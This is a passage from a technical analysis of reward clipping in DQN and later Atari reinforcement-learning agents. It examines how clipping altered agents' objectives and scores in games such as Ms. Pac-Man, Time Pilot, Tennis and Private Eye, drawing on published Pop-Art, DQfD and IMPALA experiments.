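Clipping applies to the total reward for a step, so two gains in one step count as one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that destroys two targets in the same step gets a clipped return of 1, while destroying them on successive steps gives 1.99. The equal-size condition must therefore also hold for step totals. Even if every target in a game is worth 10 points, hitting two at once gives a reward of 20, which clipping reduces to 1, the same as for a single hit.

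The effect is probably small in most games, because four frames last only a fifteenth of a second. But the return is capped at 100 only if the rewards from the four frames are summed before clipping. Clipping each frame's reward first would allow up to 4 per step and a return of up to 400.

*DQN 3.0* also uses the average raw score from its regular tests to choose which version of the network to keep. The same test loop counts the steps with a nonzero reward. In a game without penalties, that count equals the undiscounted clipped score.

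### What a lost life costs

In many Atari games the player has several lives, and losing one takes no points away. It still affects what DQN learns, because DeepMind treated a lost life as the end of the game during training. The target for the last action before a life is lost is then the clipped reward alone, so the agent learns as if it could never score again, even when the player has lives left.

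Suppose again that an agent has a clipped return of 10 as long as it survives. Losing a life costs it all 10, as much as ten immediate gains. If training did not stop there, and the agent could carry on with the same prospects after a pause of two seconds, it would lose only

$$10 - 10 \times 0.99^{30} \approx 2.6$$

In this example, the rule thus makes losing a life reduce the return by almost four times as much. The reduction is also the same for every life, since the return stops at the loss whether the player has two lives left or none.

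Clipping affects how the agent weighs this loss against a reward. Suppose it can eat a fourth ghost at once but will lose a life by doing it. With clipped rewards it would gain 1 and give up 10, so it should leave the ghost alone. With raw rewards and the same rule about lives, it would gain 1,600 and give up about 100, so it should eat the ghost. Which choice gives the higher final score depends on how many lives are left and how well the agent would use them.

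DeepMind treated a lost life as the end of the game during training but let the game continue during testing, which is another way that what the agent learns from differs from what its score measures. Hessel and colleagues call this rule quite specific to Atari and trained their own agents without it. Castro compared DQN with and without the rule, using five training runs for each, and found that it can have a large effect on performance.

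Software libraries also differ in whether they end a training episode when the agent loses a life. By default, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 do, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Two researchers who both report training DQN on clipped rewards may therefore have used different objectives.

### Clipping as aliasing

Castro describes clipping as a form of aliasing, which means that different things produce the same signal. An agent receives 1 whether the raw reward was 1 or 1,000, even if the two come from very different situations in the game. In his account, this makes the rewards partially observable, because the agent receives only some information about them.

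The term "partially observable" more commonly describes what an agent can see. A single Atari screen, for example, may show where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so DQN receives the last four screens. Castro argues that clipping similarly hides information about the rewards.

The agent cannot later recover the original reward sizes from its own records, because *DQN 3.0* clips each reward before storing the step in its memory of a million steps. The program can also divide rewards by the largest one it has received, but it clips first. When the limits are set to -1 and 1, the largest recorded reward stays at 1, so the division changes nothing.

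Aliasing may also affect how the network represents screens. Mnih and colleagues examined the last hidden layer of a network trained on Space Invaders and found that it sometimes represented two different-looking screens similarly because their expected rewards were similar. Those expected rewards are based on clipped scores, so a network could represent two situations similarly even if one typically leads to hundreds more points.

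Castro argues that clipping gives the agent an incomplete signal, which is true if the agent's task is to score points. Van Hasselt and colleagues instead describe clipping as a change to the objective. On this view, the agent's task is to maximise the clipped return, and it sees every reward in full.

For DQN, the change of objective matters more than the missing information about reward size. Many Atari games display the score, so the network's input may well show that eating a ghost has just earned 1,600 points. Even if better visual processing or a longer memory helped the network detect this, the training target for eating the ghost would still contain a reward of 1, and no update would teach the agent to prefer the ghost to a pellet because it is worth more points.

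## How did clipping cost points in Ms. Pac-Man and other games?

In their 2016 Pop-Art paper, van Hasselt and colleagues compared agents with and without clipping in 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent averaged 2,711 points, while the unclipped agent, which had learned to hunt ghosts, averaged 4,964. The unclipped agent also scored far higher in several other games. But the two agents differed in more than their rewards, and the unclipped one did much better even in Tennis, where clipping should change nothing.

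### The 2016 experiment

The researchers used the same three versions of Double DQN whose gradients they had measured: one with the usual clipping, one without it, and one with Pop-Art instead. They expected performance to drop without clipping, and they expected Pop-Art to recover much of that drop.

Pop-Art rescales the numbers that the network has to learn without changing the agent's goal. It keeps running estimates of the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training targets, and trains the network on normalised targets:

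$$\tilde y = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

To get an ordinary Q-value back, the program multiplies the network's output by $\sigma$ and adds $\mu$. A change in either estimate would therefore shift every Q-value at once, including the ones that were already right. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ of the last layer at the same moment:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w \qquad\qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

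If $\sigma$ doubles from 50 to 100, for instance, the last layer's weights halve and the Q-values stay the same. Pop-Art updates its estimates before the network learns from a new target, so an unexpectedly large target increases $\sigma$ before it affects the weights. With the setting used for Atari, a normalised target always stays between -100 and 100, however many points a game awards, while the Q-values still estimate the raw return.

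Each agent trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million agent steps. The researchers then had the best-performing agent in each game play 100 times, for up to 30 minutes each. Their appendix lists the average raw scores of random play, a human tester, the clipped agent and the Pop-Art agent. It has no scores for the version with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, so the game-by-game comparison is between the clipped agent and the Pop-Art agent.

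The Pop-Art agent differed from the clipped agent in learning from raw rewards, normalising its targets and not clipping errors. Its learning rate was 0.0001, while the original Double DQN experiments used 0.00025. The scores for the clipped agent, the human and random play came from an earlier paper, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), which reran Double DQN on the same 57 games, warns that reporting the best agent in each game should give higher scores than testing the agent at the end of training. It averaged the last three tests of five training runs and used a harder set-up, with every joystick action available and an emulator that sometimes repeats the previous action. Under these conditions, Double DQN scored 508.9 in the maze game Amidar, against 1,793.3 in the 2016 table. That difference is larger than the 2016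 difference between the clipped Double DQN agent and the unclipped Pop-Art agent, which scored 782.5.

### Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

Van Hasselt and colleagues described how Double DQN, not the original DQN, played Ms. Pac-Man. The original DQN had scored 2,311 points in DeepMind's 2015 tests, which lasted up to five minutes. The scores in the 2016 table are as follows.

| Player | Average raw score |
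|---|---:|
| Random play | 307.3 |
| Double DQN with clipping | 2,711.4 |
| Double DQN with Pop-Art | 4,963.8 |
| Human tester | 6,951.6 |

The clipped agent scored 2,711 points, and the unclipped agent scored 2,252 more. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain all of this gap. The original Double DQN paper reported 3,210 points for its clipped agent, so two published results for nearly the same agent differ by about 500 points. The unclipped agent scored well above both. The longer time limit in the later tests can't explain its lead over the 3,210 points either, because the clipped agent in those tests had the same 30 minutes and scored lower than 3,210.

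The starting position matters more. When van Hasselt and colleagues started the agents from positions in human games, DQN scored 763.5 and Double DQN 1,401.8. The 2016 comparison instead began each game with idle steps, which make no difference in Ms. Pac-Man. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the game opens with an inactive period longer than the idle steps, so every play starts the same way. The 100 test plays varied only because of the agent's occasional random actions. Both agents could therefore have relied partly on a route learned for that opening, and the scores don't measure how well either would hunt ghosts from an unfamiliar position.

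According to the Pop-Art paper, the clipped agent "does not care more about ghosts than pellets", while the Pop-Art agent "learns to actively hunt ghosts". Two years later, van Hasselt and Hessel made a stronger claim in a DeepMind blog post, writing that clipping results in agents that eat only pellets and never chase ghosts.

The earlier wording fits the incentives better. Clipping gives an agent no reason to pass up a ghost within easy reach. The agent may still have passed up such ghosts, for example because it had learned to avoid ghosts of any colour, but clipping alone doesn't imply that.

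Both descriptions rest on videos and scores. The videos show a difference in play, but neither account says how many ghosts each agent ate, or how often it chased a blue ghost that it could have caught. Counting these would not have been hard. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) set up a ghost-catching task on the first level of the game, with four power pellets and four ghosts, so an agent could catch a ghost up to 16 times in one attempt.

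The scores don't show how many ghosts each agent ate. An agent can collect points by eating pellets alone through several levels, so the clipped agent could have reached 2,711 points with no ghosts or with several. The gain from Pop-Art was smaller than the 3,000 points for a single full chain of ghosts, and about the same as eleven first ghosts at 200 points each. The unclipped agent hunted ghosts in the video, but it scored only 4,964 points in a whole game. Four full chains on the first level would bring 12,000 points, so on average it cannot have caught most of the ghosts available to it.

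How much this narrowed the gap to human play depends on which human score is the baseline. The human-normalised score rose from 36% to 70% using the tester's score from the 2016 table, but only from 16% to 30% using the 15,693 points scored by DeepMind's 2015 tester. Skilled players do far better than either tester. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* gives 266,330 as the highest human score found, so clipping can explain only a small part of the gap between these agents and good human players.

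### Bonus boxes and divers

In *Graying the black box*, a 2016 study from outside DeepMind, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor examined the value estimates of trained DQNs. For each of three games, they recorded these estimates and the activations of the network's last hidden layer on 120,000 screens. They mapped the screens so that those with similar internal representations were close together, then checked which game features, such as the number of lives left, went with each region.

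One of the games was Pacman, in which an ordinary brick was worth 1 point. A bonus brick in a corner of the maze was worth 5 and made the ghosts vulnerable for a while. A box worth 100 points occasionally appeared. The network gave screens with the box lower values than other screens, although a player should value them highly. Zahavy and colleagues considered this a clear effect of clipping.

Clipping explains only part of that result. It makes the box worth the same as a brick, which would explain why the network didn't value these screens much more highly than others. But a box worth 1 is still better than no box, so something else must have made the values lower than those of other screens. Perhaps the box tended to appear when few bricks were left or when ghosts were close, although the paper doesn't test this.

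The clipped agent in Pacman still pursued the bonus bricks, collecting them in a regular order at regular times. Clipping removed their extra 4 points, but a bonus brick also gives the player a few seconds of safety, and surviving lets the agent collect more rewards later. A clipped agent can therefore learn to seek a valuable object for the later rewards it makes possible, even when clipping removes its extra points.

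In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots enemies and rescues divers. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, but the player gets the diver bonus only after collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. Zahavy and colleagues put DQN's score at about 5,000 and human experts' at about 100,000. Their agent shot enemies but never collected more than two divers or explored the bottom of the screen. It sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

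They said the long delay was the main difficulty and added that clipping shrinks the bonus. The 2016 scores suggest that clipping was not the main obstacle. With raw rewards and Pop-Art, Double DQN scored 10,932 in Seaquest, less than the clipped agent's 16,453. A larger bonus doesn't help an agent that has never earned it by bringing six divers to the surface.

### Centipede, Gopher, Frostbite and Venture

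Scores in several games improved far more than in Ms. Pac-Man when van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, but there is less evidence about how the agents played those games.

| Game | Random | Human | Clipped | Unclipped | Evidence about play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 | Video |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 | Scores only |
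| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,683 | 3,470 | Scores only |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 98 | 1,172 | Scores only |

In Centipede, the unclipped agent scored nine times as much as the clipped agent and four times as much as the human tester. Clipping could plausibly matter a lot in this game, because shooting a mushroom earns 1 point while the rarest targets earn hundreds. One peer reviewer of the paper by van Hasselt and colleagues found the supplementary video of Centipede especially convincing. The paper itself mentions the higher score but doesn't describe what the agent did differently, so it's unclear from the text alone whether the agent went for the more valuable targets or just survived longer.

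In Gopher, both agents were far better than the human, and the unclipped one scored almost four times as much as the clipped one. In Frostbite, the human-normalised score rose from 38% to 80% without clipping, which the paper calls near-human. The paper doesn't connect either gain with a change in strategy. A score can rise because the agent has started to prefer larger rewards, which would fit the explanation from clipping, or because the network has learned to do the same things better.

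Venture had one of the largest gains relative to human play, from 8% to 99%, though the paper doesn't discuss it. Random play scored nothing there, and the clipped agent averaged only 98 points per game, so it rarely scored much either. It may have had trouble learning to find any rewards, in which case their size was not the problem. Pop-Art could still have helped by enlarging targets that were very small because rewards were so rare.

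### Private Eye and logarithmic rewards

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues at DeepMind blamed clipping for DQN's weakness in many of the games where humans do better. For *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), they had a person play 42 randomly chosen Atari games and used the recordings to help train agents. They noticed that the person's advantage over DQN often came from large rewards. In the detective game Private Eye, for example, some actions bring 25,000 points and others 10, but clipping reduces both to 1, so DQN has no reason to prefer the larger reward.

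Hester and colleagues replaced clipping with a logarithm:

$$r_{\text{agent}} = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\log(1 + |r|)$$

This keeps the rewards in order of size while greatly reducing the differences between them. With natural logarithms, the values are as follows.

| Raw reward | Clipped reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 2.40 |
| 200 | 1 | 5.30 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 7.38 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 10.13 |

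With logarithmic rewards, the agent can tell 25,000 points from 10, but it treats the larger reward as about four times as valuable instead of 2,500 times, so its goal still differs from the game score. In the earlier example of two routes in Ms. Pac-Man, the ten pellets would have a discounted return of 22.9 and the four ghosts 19.8, so even this agent should choose the pellets.

The researchers trained three kinds of agent. DQfD, their proposed method, learned from both the human recordings and its own play. The second learned only from its own play, using a more advanced version of Double DQN. The third copied the human's choices and never used rewards. The Private Eye scores, shown alongside those of the 2016 agents, show what held the agents back.

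| Agent in Private Eye | Rewards | Human recordings | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Double DQN | Clipped | No | 129.7 |
| Double DQN with Pop-Art | Raw | No | 286.7 |
| Advanced Double DQN | Logarithmic | No | 154.3 |
| DQfD | Logarithmic | Yes | 42,457.2 |
| Imitation only | None | Yes | 43,047.8 |

In Private Eye, the agents without recordings evidently could not find the large rewards by themselves. If clipping were the main reason for DQN's failure, an agent with raw or logarithmic rewards should have done much better, but neither agent without recordings averaged even 300 points, while the human demonstrator scored more than 70,000. The imitation agent scored 43,048 without any rewards, slightly more than DQfD scored with them. An agent that almost never receives 25,000 points will behave much the same whether the program records them as 25,000, 10.13 or 1.

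Hester and colleagues were right about the incentive, but their scores in Private Eye mostly show how valuable the demonstrations were. Their broader diagnosis is doubtful too. An agent trained without demonstrations, and with logarithmic rewards instead of clipped ones, still scored less than the worst human demonstration in 13 of the 42 games, including Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Clipping therefore can't have been the only reason humans did better in those games.

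Logarithmic rewards may have helped in other games, but the experiment can't show how much, because every agent that learned from rewards used the logarithm instead of clipping. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent without recordings scored 3,684, more than the clipped Double DQN of 2016 but less than the Pop-Art agent. It also had other improvements over Double DQN, such as learning more often from surprising experiences, so its advantage over the clipped agent may have nothing to do with the rewards. DQfD scored 4,696 in the same game, and the person it learned from had scored between 31,781 and 55,021.

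### Bowling, Pitfall and Skiing

Clipping could lower scores in a game with a fairly narrow range of rewards, such as Bowling. A ball that knocks down one pin and a ball that knocks down nine both earn a clipped reward of 1, so an agent trained on clipped rewards has little incentive to aim well as long as it hits something. A strike can even be a disadvantage, because it earns one reward in a frame where two poor balls might earn two.

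In the 2016 comparison, the score in Bowling rose, as expected, from 68.1 with clipping to 102.1 with Pop-Art, compared with 160.7 for the human. But an agent that Hester and colleagues trained with logarithmic rewards and no recordings of human play scored only 71.0, although its rewards also distinguished good balls from bad ones. Neither paper describes how its agents bowled, so the reason for the improvement in 2016 remains unclear.

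In Pitfall, as in Private Eye, telling large rewards from small ones was of little use to an agent that found none. Hester and colleagues suggest that Pitfall may be the hardest Atari game, because losses are common and gains are very rare. The clipped agent of 2016 averaged -29.9 points and the Pop-Art agent -2.6, while the human scored 6,463.7. An agent can get close to zero by avoiding losses without finding any treasure. The agent with logarithmic rewards and no recordings scored 0.0. With recordings, DQfD averaged 57.3 over its best stretch of training, and the imitation agent scored 182.8.

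In Skiing, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, the clipped agent scored -9,022 and the unclipped Pop-Art agent scored -13,585. The human tester scored -4,337. Clipping gives every step of a run the same penalty, so the agent has a simple reason to finish quickly. It also hides the size of the penalty for missed gates, which comes at the end of the run, but the clipped agent evidently lost fewer points because of this than the unclipped agent lost in other ways.

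### Games where clipping should make no difference

Games whose rewards are already plus or minus one can serve as controls for the 2016 comparison. A large change in one of them must have a cause other than clipping.

| Game | Random | Human | Clipped | Unclipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | -20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| Ice Hockey | -11.2 | 0.9 | -2.7 | -4.1 |
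| Enduro | 0.0 | 860.5 | 1,211.8 | 2,002.1 |
| Tennis | -23.8 | -8.3 | -22.8 | 12.1 |

Clipping changes nothing in Pong, and it probably changes little or nothing in Freeway, Ice Hockey and Tennis, where the score also changes by one point at a time. Freeway gives a point for each crossing of the road, and Ice Hockey counts goals. In Tennis, the agent gains or loses one for each point played. Losing a set 6-0 without winning a point would therefore give a score of -24, which fits the average of -23.8 for random play.

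Enduro is a less exact control. Its score counts the cars the player overtakes, and a fast driver might pass two within one agent step, which clipping would count as one. This could give the unclipped agent a slightly stronger incentive to drive fast through traffic, but it seems unlikely to explain a 65% increase.

The scores in Pong and Freeway hardly changed, but they had little room to improve. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, and the clipped agent was already winning by 20.9 on average. In Freeway, time limits the number of crossings, and both agents made about 33. These results show that Pop-Art did no harm where the clipped agent already played almost perfectly, but they are weak evidence of what it could do for an agent that was still playing badly.

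In Tennis, the clipped agent lost nearly every point, which left plenty of room for improvement. The unclipped agent won by a clear margin and beat the human tester's result. The human-normalised score rose by 225 percentage points, compared with 34 in Ms. Pac-Man. Both agents had the same rewards in Tennis, so the improvement can't have come from a different objective.

One possible cause is the normalisation itself. If points are rare, the clipped returns are small and vary little. If the targets typically vary by 0.1, for example, Pop-Art would divide them by about 0.1, making the differences between them ten times larger. This fits the gradient measurements described earlier, which varied much less between games with Pop-Art. The different learning rate or the lack of error clipping may also have helped. Luck may have too, because a small difference in how well an agent learns to return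 the ball can decide whether it loses almost every point or wins most of them.

Other results confirm that scores can change a great deal while the rewards stay clipped. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, all earlier variants of DQN used clipping. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several of these variants, lists their scores. In Asterix, DQN scored 4,359, Double DQN scored 17,357, and a variant that replays surprising experiences more often scored 41,268. Enduro scores also vary between clipped agents. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives human-normalised scores of 97% for DQN and 37% for Gorila, a version that trains on many machines at once.

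Differences of this size make it unsafe to attribute a higher score to raw rewards without other evidence. The gains in Gopher, Frostbite and Venture could have the same explanations as the gain in Tennis. The evidence is stronger for Ms. Pac-Man, because the agent's behaviour changed as expected from the change in rewards. An agent that merely learned faster or more reliably from clipped rewards would have got better at collecting pellets, but would have had no new reason to go after ghosts. Some of the extra 2,252 points may still have come from better play in general.

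A fairer test would use Pop-Art in both agents and clip the rewards of only one. A reviewer of the paper by van Hasselt and colleagues asked for this, called it "definitely an important experiment", and wondered whether Pop-Art might do even better with clipped rewards. The published paper doesn't include the experiment. DeepMind made the comparison two years later in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), using a different agent and a single network that had to play all 57 games with no input identifying the game. According to van Hasselt and Hessel, the median score was above the human level with and without clipping.

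## Why does clipping often raise the raw score?

Agents trained on clipped rewards often get higher raw scores than agents trained on the raw rewards themselves. Clipping makes learning easier, and in many Atari games an agent that earns rewards frequently also gets a high raw score. In some games, though, the clipped agent scored higher only because the unclipped one had failed to learn.

### The totals over 57 games

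In the 2016 comparison, the unclipped agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. The 32 include one tie, Montezuma's Revenge, where neither agent scored a point. Van Hasselt and colleagues subtracted the clipped agent's human-normalised score from the unclipped agent's in each game and reported a median difference of 0.4 percentage points and a mean of 34.

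The median is the difference in the middle game when all 57 are ranked by difference. By the published raw scores, that game is Pitfall, where both agents averaged slightly below zero. Although the median is close to zero, the two agents were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 16 games, and more than 100 apart in 15. The unclipped agent was ahead in seven of those 15 and the clipped agent in eight.

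Very large differences affect the mean but not the median. These are the five largest.

| Game | Human minus random | Unclipped minus clipped | Difference in human-normalised score (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gopher | 2,155 | +41,377 | +1,920 |
| Atlantis | 16,178 | +234,020 | +1,447 |
| Assault | 520 | +3,618 | +696 |
| Star Gunner | 9,586 | -59,553 | -621 |
| Video Pinball | 1,411 | -253,655 | -17,977 |

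Gopher alone adds 1,920 / 57, or about 34 points, to the mean, which is as much as the whole reported figure.

The published raw scores give a mean of about -256% over all 57 games, not the reported +34%. The mean is so low because of Video Pinball, where the human tester barely beat random play. Counting random play as zero in that game gives almost exactly the reported mean, so the researchers may have made an error there. Either way, the mean depends so heavily on a few games that it is a poor measure of how clipping affects a typical one.

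### The mothership in Time Pilot

In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent got the large rewards it pursued but scored fewer points overall than the clipped agent. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved. The clipped agent averaged 8,339 points and the unclipped agent 4,870. The human tester scored 5,229, and random play scored 3,568.

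Van Hasselt and colleagues said the clipped agent's strategy was safer and more homogeneous, and earned more points in the long run. They suggested that the unclipped agent missed this long-run advantage because a discount factor of 0.99 makes an agent short-sighted. Both agents effectively considered only about the next dozen seconds.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a careful player earns 50 points a second and survives for 160 seconds, while a player who rushes ahead earns 100 points a second but survives for only 48 seconds.

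| Measure | Careful play | Rushing ahead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final score | 8,000 | 4,800 |
| Raw return at the start | 357 | 714 |

The careful player finishes with a much higher raw score, but rushing has twice the discounted return, because rewards after the first half-minute are discounted to almost nothing. An unclipped agent that chose to rush would have correctly maximized the return it was trained on, despite its lower score.

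Clipping made every target count as 1, so the mothership was no longer worth more than the others. This happened to favour a strategy that worked better over a whole game, although the clipped agent had the same discount factor and so wasn't planning further ahead. Clipping and discounting both moved the agent's goal away from the raw score, but in Time Pilot clipping seems to have offset some of the harm done by discounting.

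This explanation fits the scores and the behaviour, but the researchers didn't test it by training the unclipped agent with a higher discount factor. If the explanation is right, that agent should rush ahead less.

### Unclipped agents that scored less than random play

Some of the clipped agent's largest wins have a simpler explanation. In three games, the unclipped agent scored slightly less than random play.

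| Game | Random | Human | Clipped | Unclipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 4,757 | 7,492 | 483 |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 5,809 | 775 |

An agent that trains on raw rewards but collects fewer of them than random play has failed at its task, so we can't use its score to judge whether raw rewards are a worse goal than clipped ones. A competent unclipped agent might have scored either more or less than 60,142 in Star Gunner.

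The paper doesn't explain these failures. One possible cause is Pop-Art, which adjusts its scale to recent targets. When Schaul and colleagues used it in a later agent, the agent's training losses in Asterix jumped sharply and its performance collapsed several times. They blamed the speed at which Pop-Art adapts. The same problem may have occurred in Star Gunner, but the agent was different and nobody has published a similar analysis.

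Leaving out the three games would raise the median difference only from +0.4 to about +2.3 percentage points, so the two agents would still be roughly balanced without them, although these games account for some of the most striking wins for clipping.

The unclipped agent did worse than the clipped one in Skiing in 2016, perhaps also because it failed to learn. Skiing gives a penalty at every step, and a network whose estimates start near zero can need 500 million frames to learn how low the returns are. Schaul and colleagues later started the estimates near the average return instead, and their agent passed human level on raw rewards within two billion frames, about ten times as much training as the 2016 agents had.

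The unclipped agent's losses in Q\*bert and Defender are harder to classify. It scored 5,237 in Q\*bert, against 15,089 for the clipped agent, and 11,099 in Defender, against 35,339. It clearly learned something in both games, since random play scores 164 and 2,875. But the paper doesn't describe how the agent played, so it could have pursued the wrong rewards, as in Time Pilot, or learned less well.

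### A comparison with eight runs per game

In 2019, Hessel and colleagues compared clipping with Pop-Art again, using an actor-critic agent, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates the return. They trained a separate agent for each game with each of eight random seeds, averaged the scores over the seeds, and took the median human-normalised score across the games.

Three versions of the agent differed only in how they handled rewards. The first clipped them, the second learned from raw rewards with Pop-Art, and the third learned from raw rewards without rescaling. The agents of 2016 also differed in other settings.

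The third version did very poorly, even though it used RMSProp and limited the overall length of each gradient, which should have given it some protection against large rewards. Pop-Art did much better, but clipping kept what the researchers called a "significant edge" over it. Pop-Art beat clipping in several games. In Centipede, for example, Pop-Art scored much higher, while the clipped agent got stuck with a poor strategy.

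Pop-Art doesn't change the agent's goal, so its advantage over plain raw rewards must come from better-scaled updates. Clipping's further advantage over Pop-Art could come from changing the goal or from weaknesses in Pop-Art.

Short-sightedness is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. These agents adjusted their own discount factors during training, guided by the undiscounted return. An agent's horizon, which is one divided by one minus the discount factor, is roughly how many steps ahead it looks. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps. The agent with Pop-Art extended its horizon to almost 1,000 steps or more in Robotank and Bank Heist, but shortened it in Surround. Clipping still did better overall, even though the agent with Pop-Art could look further ahead.

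Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent directly on undiscounted returns, which are closer to the score used in testing. It did very poorly overall, despite an excellent result in Bowling. Training on a goal closer to the raw score therefore doesn't guarantee a higher raw score, because that goal may be too hard for the agent to learn.

### One network for all 57 games

The 2019 experiment changed both the goal and the method of scaling, because the clipped agent didn't use Pop-Art. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* had already varied the two separately in 2018. DeepMind's researchers trained a single network to play all 57 games, with and without clipping, and with and without Pop-Art. Their agent, IMPALA, is an actor-critic that learns from many copies of the games running in parallel. Pop-Art kept a separate mean and standard deviation for each game.

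The table gives the median human-normalised scores from idle starts and from positions in human games.

| Agent | Rewards | Idle starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IMPALA | Clipped | 59.7% | 28.5% |
| IMPALA | Raw | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | Clipped | 110.7% | 101.5% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | Raw | 107.0% | 93.7% |

The paper's text gives about 101% for the last agent instead of the 107.0% in its results table, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison much.

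When clipping was removed without Pop-Art, the median score was 0.3%, which means the agent learned almost nothing in at least half of the games. All the games shared one network, so those with large returns produced the largest updates and interfered with learning the rest. An agent that trains on one game at a time doesn't have this problem, so DQN probably needed clipping less than this result suggests.

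With Pop-Art, removing clipping lowered the median score by only 3.7 percentage points with idle starts and 7.8 with human starts. Most of clipping's benefit in this agent therefore came from controlling the scale of the updates, which Pop-Art can also do. The small remaining advantage may come from pursuing clipped rewards instead of the raw score, or it could be due to chance.

Clipped games still differ in how often they give rewards, so adding Pop-Art normalisation to the clipped agent nearly doubled its median score. The improvement didn't come from the extra outputs that Pop-Art needs for each game, because an agent with those outputs but no normalisation did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA.

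Large changes in individual games might not show up in the medians, as happened in 2016. An agent trained on raw rewards might gain a lot in some games and lose as much in others without changing the median.

### Mixed results from other agents

Schaul and colleagues compared clipping with several methods that keep the raw rewards, including Pop-Art. Their agent had a discount factor of 0.997, so its horizon was about three times as long as DQN's. Clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the other methods. But the researchers trained only one agent per game, and a few games can dominate the mean.

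A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the clipped goal itself can help. The researchers trained a network to estimate ten different returns at once, using clipped and raw rewards with five discount factors each. At the start of every game, the agent picked whichever of these ten goals was most likely to bring a high raw score. This agent did much better than one with a single goal, as long as the researchers balanced the sizes of the ten errors. They attributed a good part of the improvement to the agent's freedom to pursue clipped rewards when that brought more points. The choice of discount factors may have helped too.

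*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tested PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, on 57 games with three training runs each. PPO also did much worse without clipping, but it regained most of the lost performance when the researchers added several techniques for handling large returns. In the most effective one, the network learned to predict a logarithm of the return, which the program then converted back into points. This leaves the agent's goal unchanged, unlike the logarithmic rewards that Hester and colleagues used. Even with all the techniques, PPO on raw rewards did slightly worse than ordinary PPO with clipping.

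*DNA* (2022), a paper on a variant of PPO with two separate networks, reported that clipping rewards had no advantage over normalising them, either for PPO or for its new agent. The researchers had chosen normalisation because they worried that clipping would give the agent the wrong goal. Their result covers only five games, but it suggests that the benefit of clipping depends on the agent and on the alternative used. They thought that deep Q-learning might still need clipping, because clipping reduces the variance of the returns.

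### Why counting rewards can work

Hessel and colleagues concluded that clipping probably does more than control the scale of the updates. They argued that how often an agent receives rewards is a very good guide to its success in many Atari games, and that an agent may also learn more easily when it pursues frequent rewards. Schaul and colleagues similarly wrote that collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, suits the design of many of these games.

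In a game without penalties, the raw score is the number of steps on which the agent scores, $N$, multiplied by the average number of points it gets on those steps, $\bar m$:

$$\text{raw score} = N \times \bar m$$

Clipping encourages the agent to increase $N$ and gives it no reason to increase $\bar m$. This raises the raw score if $\bar m$ is much the same for every good strategy. It can also raise the score when $\bar m$ varies, as long as $N$ rises by a larger factor than $\bar m$ falls. This condition often fails in Ms. Pac-Man. In the earlier example of two routes, choosing the pellets increased $N$ from 4 to 10 but lowered $\bar m$ from 750 to 10.

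Clipping can also make it easier to tell which action has the higher average reward. Suppose one action always earns 10 points, while another earns 1,600 points once in a hundred attempts and nothing otherwise. The second averages 16 points, but its results vary so much that the agent would need to try it about 2,800 times before the 6-point difference was twice the standard error. With clipped rewards, the averages are 1 and 0.01, so a few attempts are enough to separate them, although the first action now has the higher average.

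The clipped agent in this example quickly settles on the worse action, which earns 6 fewer points per attempt. In a real game, though, an agent that soon learns to collect small rewards reliably can outscore one that is still learning whether a rare large reward is worth pursuing. Pop-Art doesn't remove the difficulty of learning this, because dividing all the rewards by the same number shrinks the noise by the same factor as the difference between the actions' average rewards.

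Clipping also makes small rewards count for more relative to large ones. Dividing all rewards by one number, as Pop-Art in effect does, can leave an agent that eats only pellets early in training with a very weak learning signal, whereas clipping makes each pellet worth 1. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* describes this as an increase in the effective density of rewards, although clipping doesn't add any rewards.

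Hessel and colleagues also suggested that clipping may change how an agent explores and how willing it is to take risks, but they left both ideas to future research. The effect on risk follows from the earlier example, in which a clipped agent should leave a ghost alone because going after it means losing a life. The agent should play more cautiously whenever large rewards are dangerous to get, which would fit the safer play in Time Pilot.

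Clipping could help or hurt exploration. An agent that values every reward equally may keep moving through the game to find the next one, and so discover more of the game, while an agent with raw rewards may keep returning to one large reward that it found early. But clipping could also lead an agent to keep collecting small rewards nearby instead of exploring, which may be what happened to the clipped agent in Centipede. Researchers could test these ideas by recording how often clipped and unclipped agents lose a life and how much of the game they reach during training.

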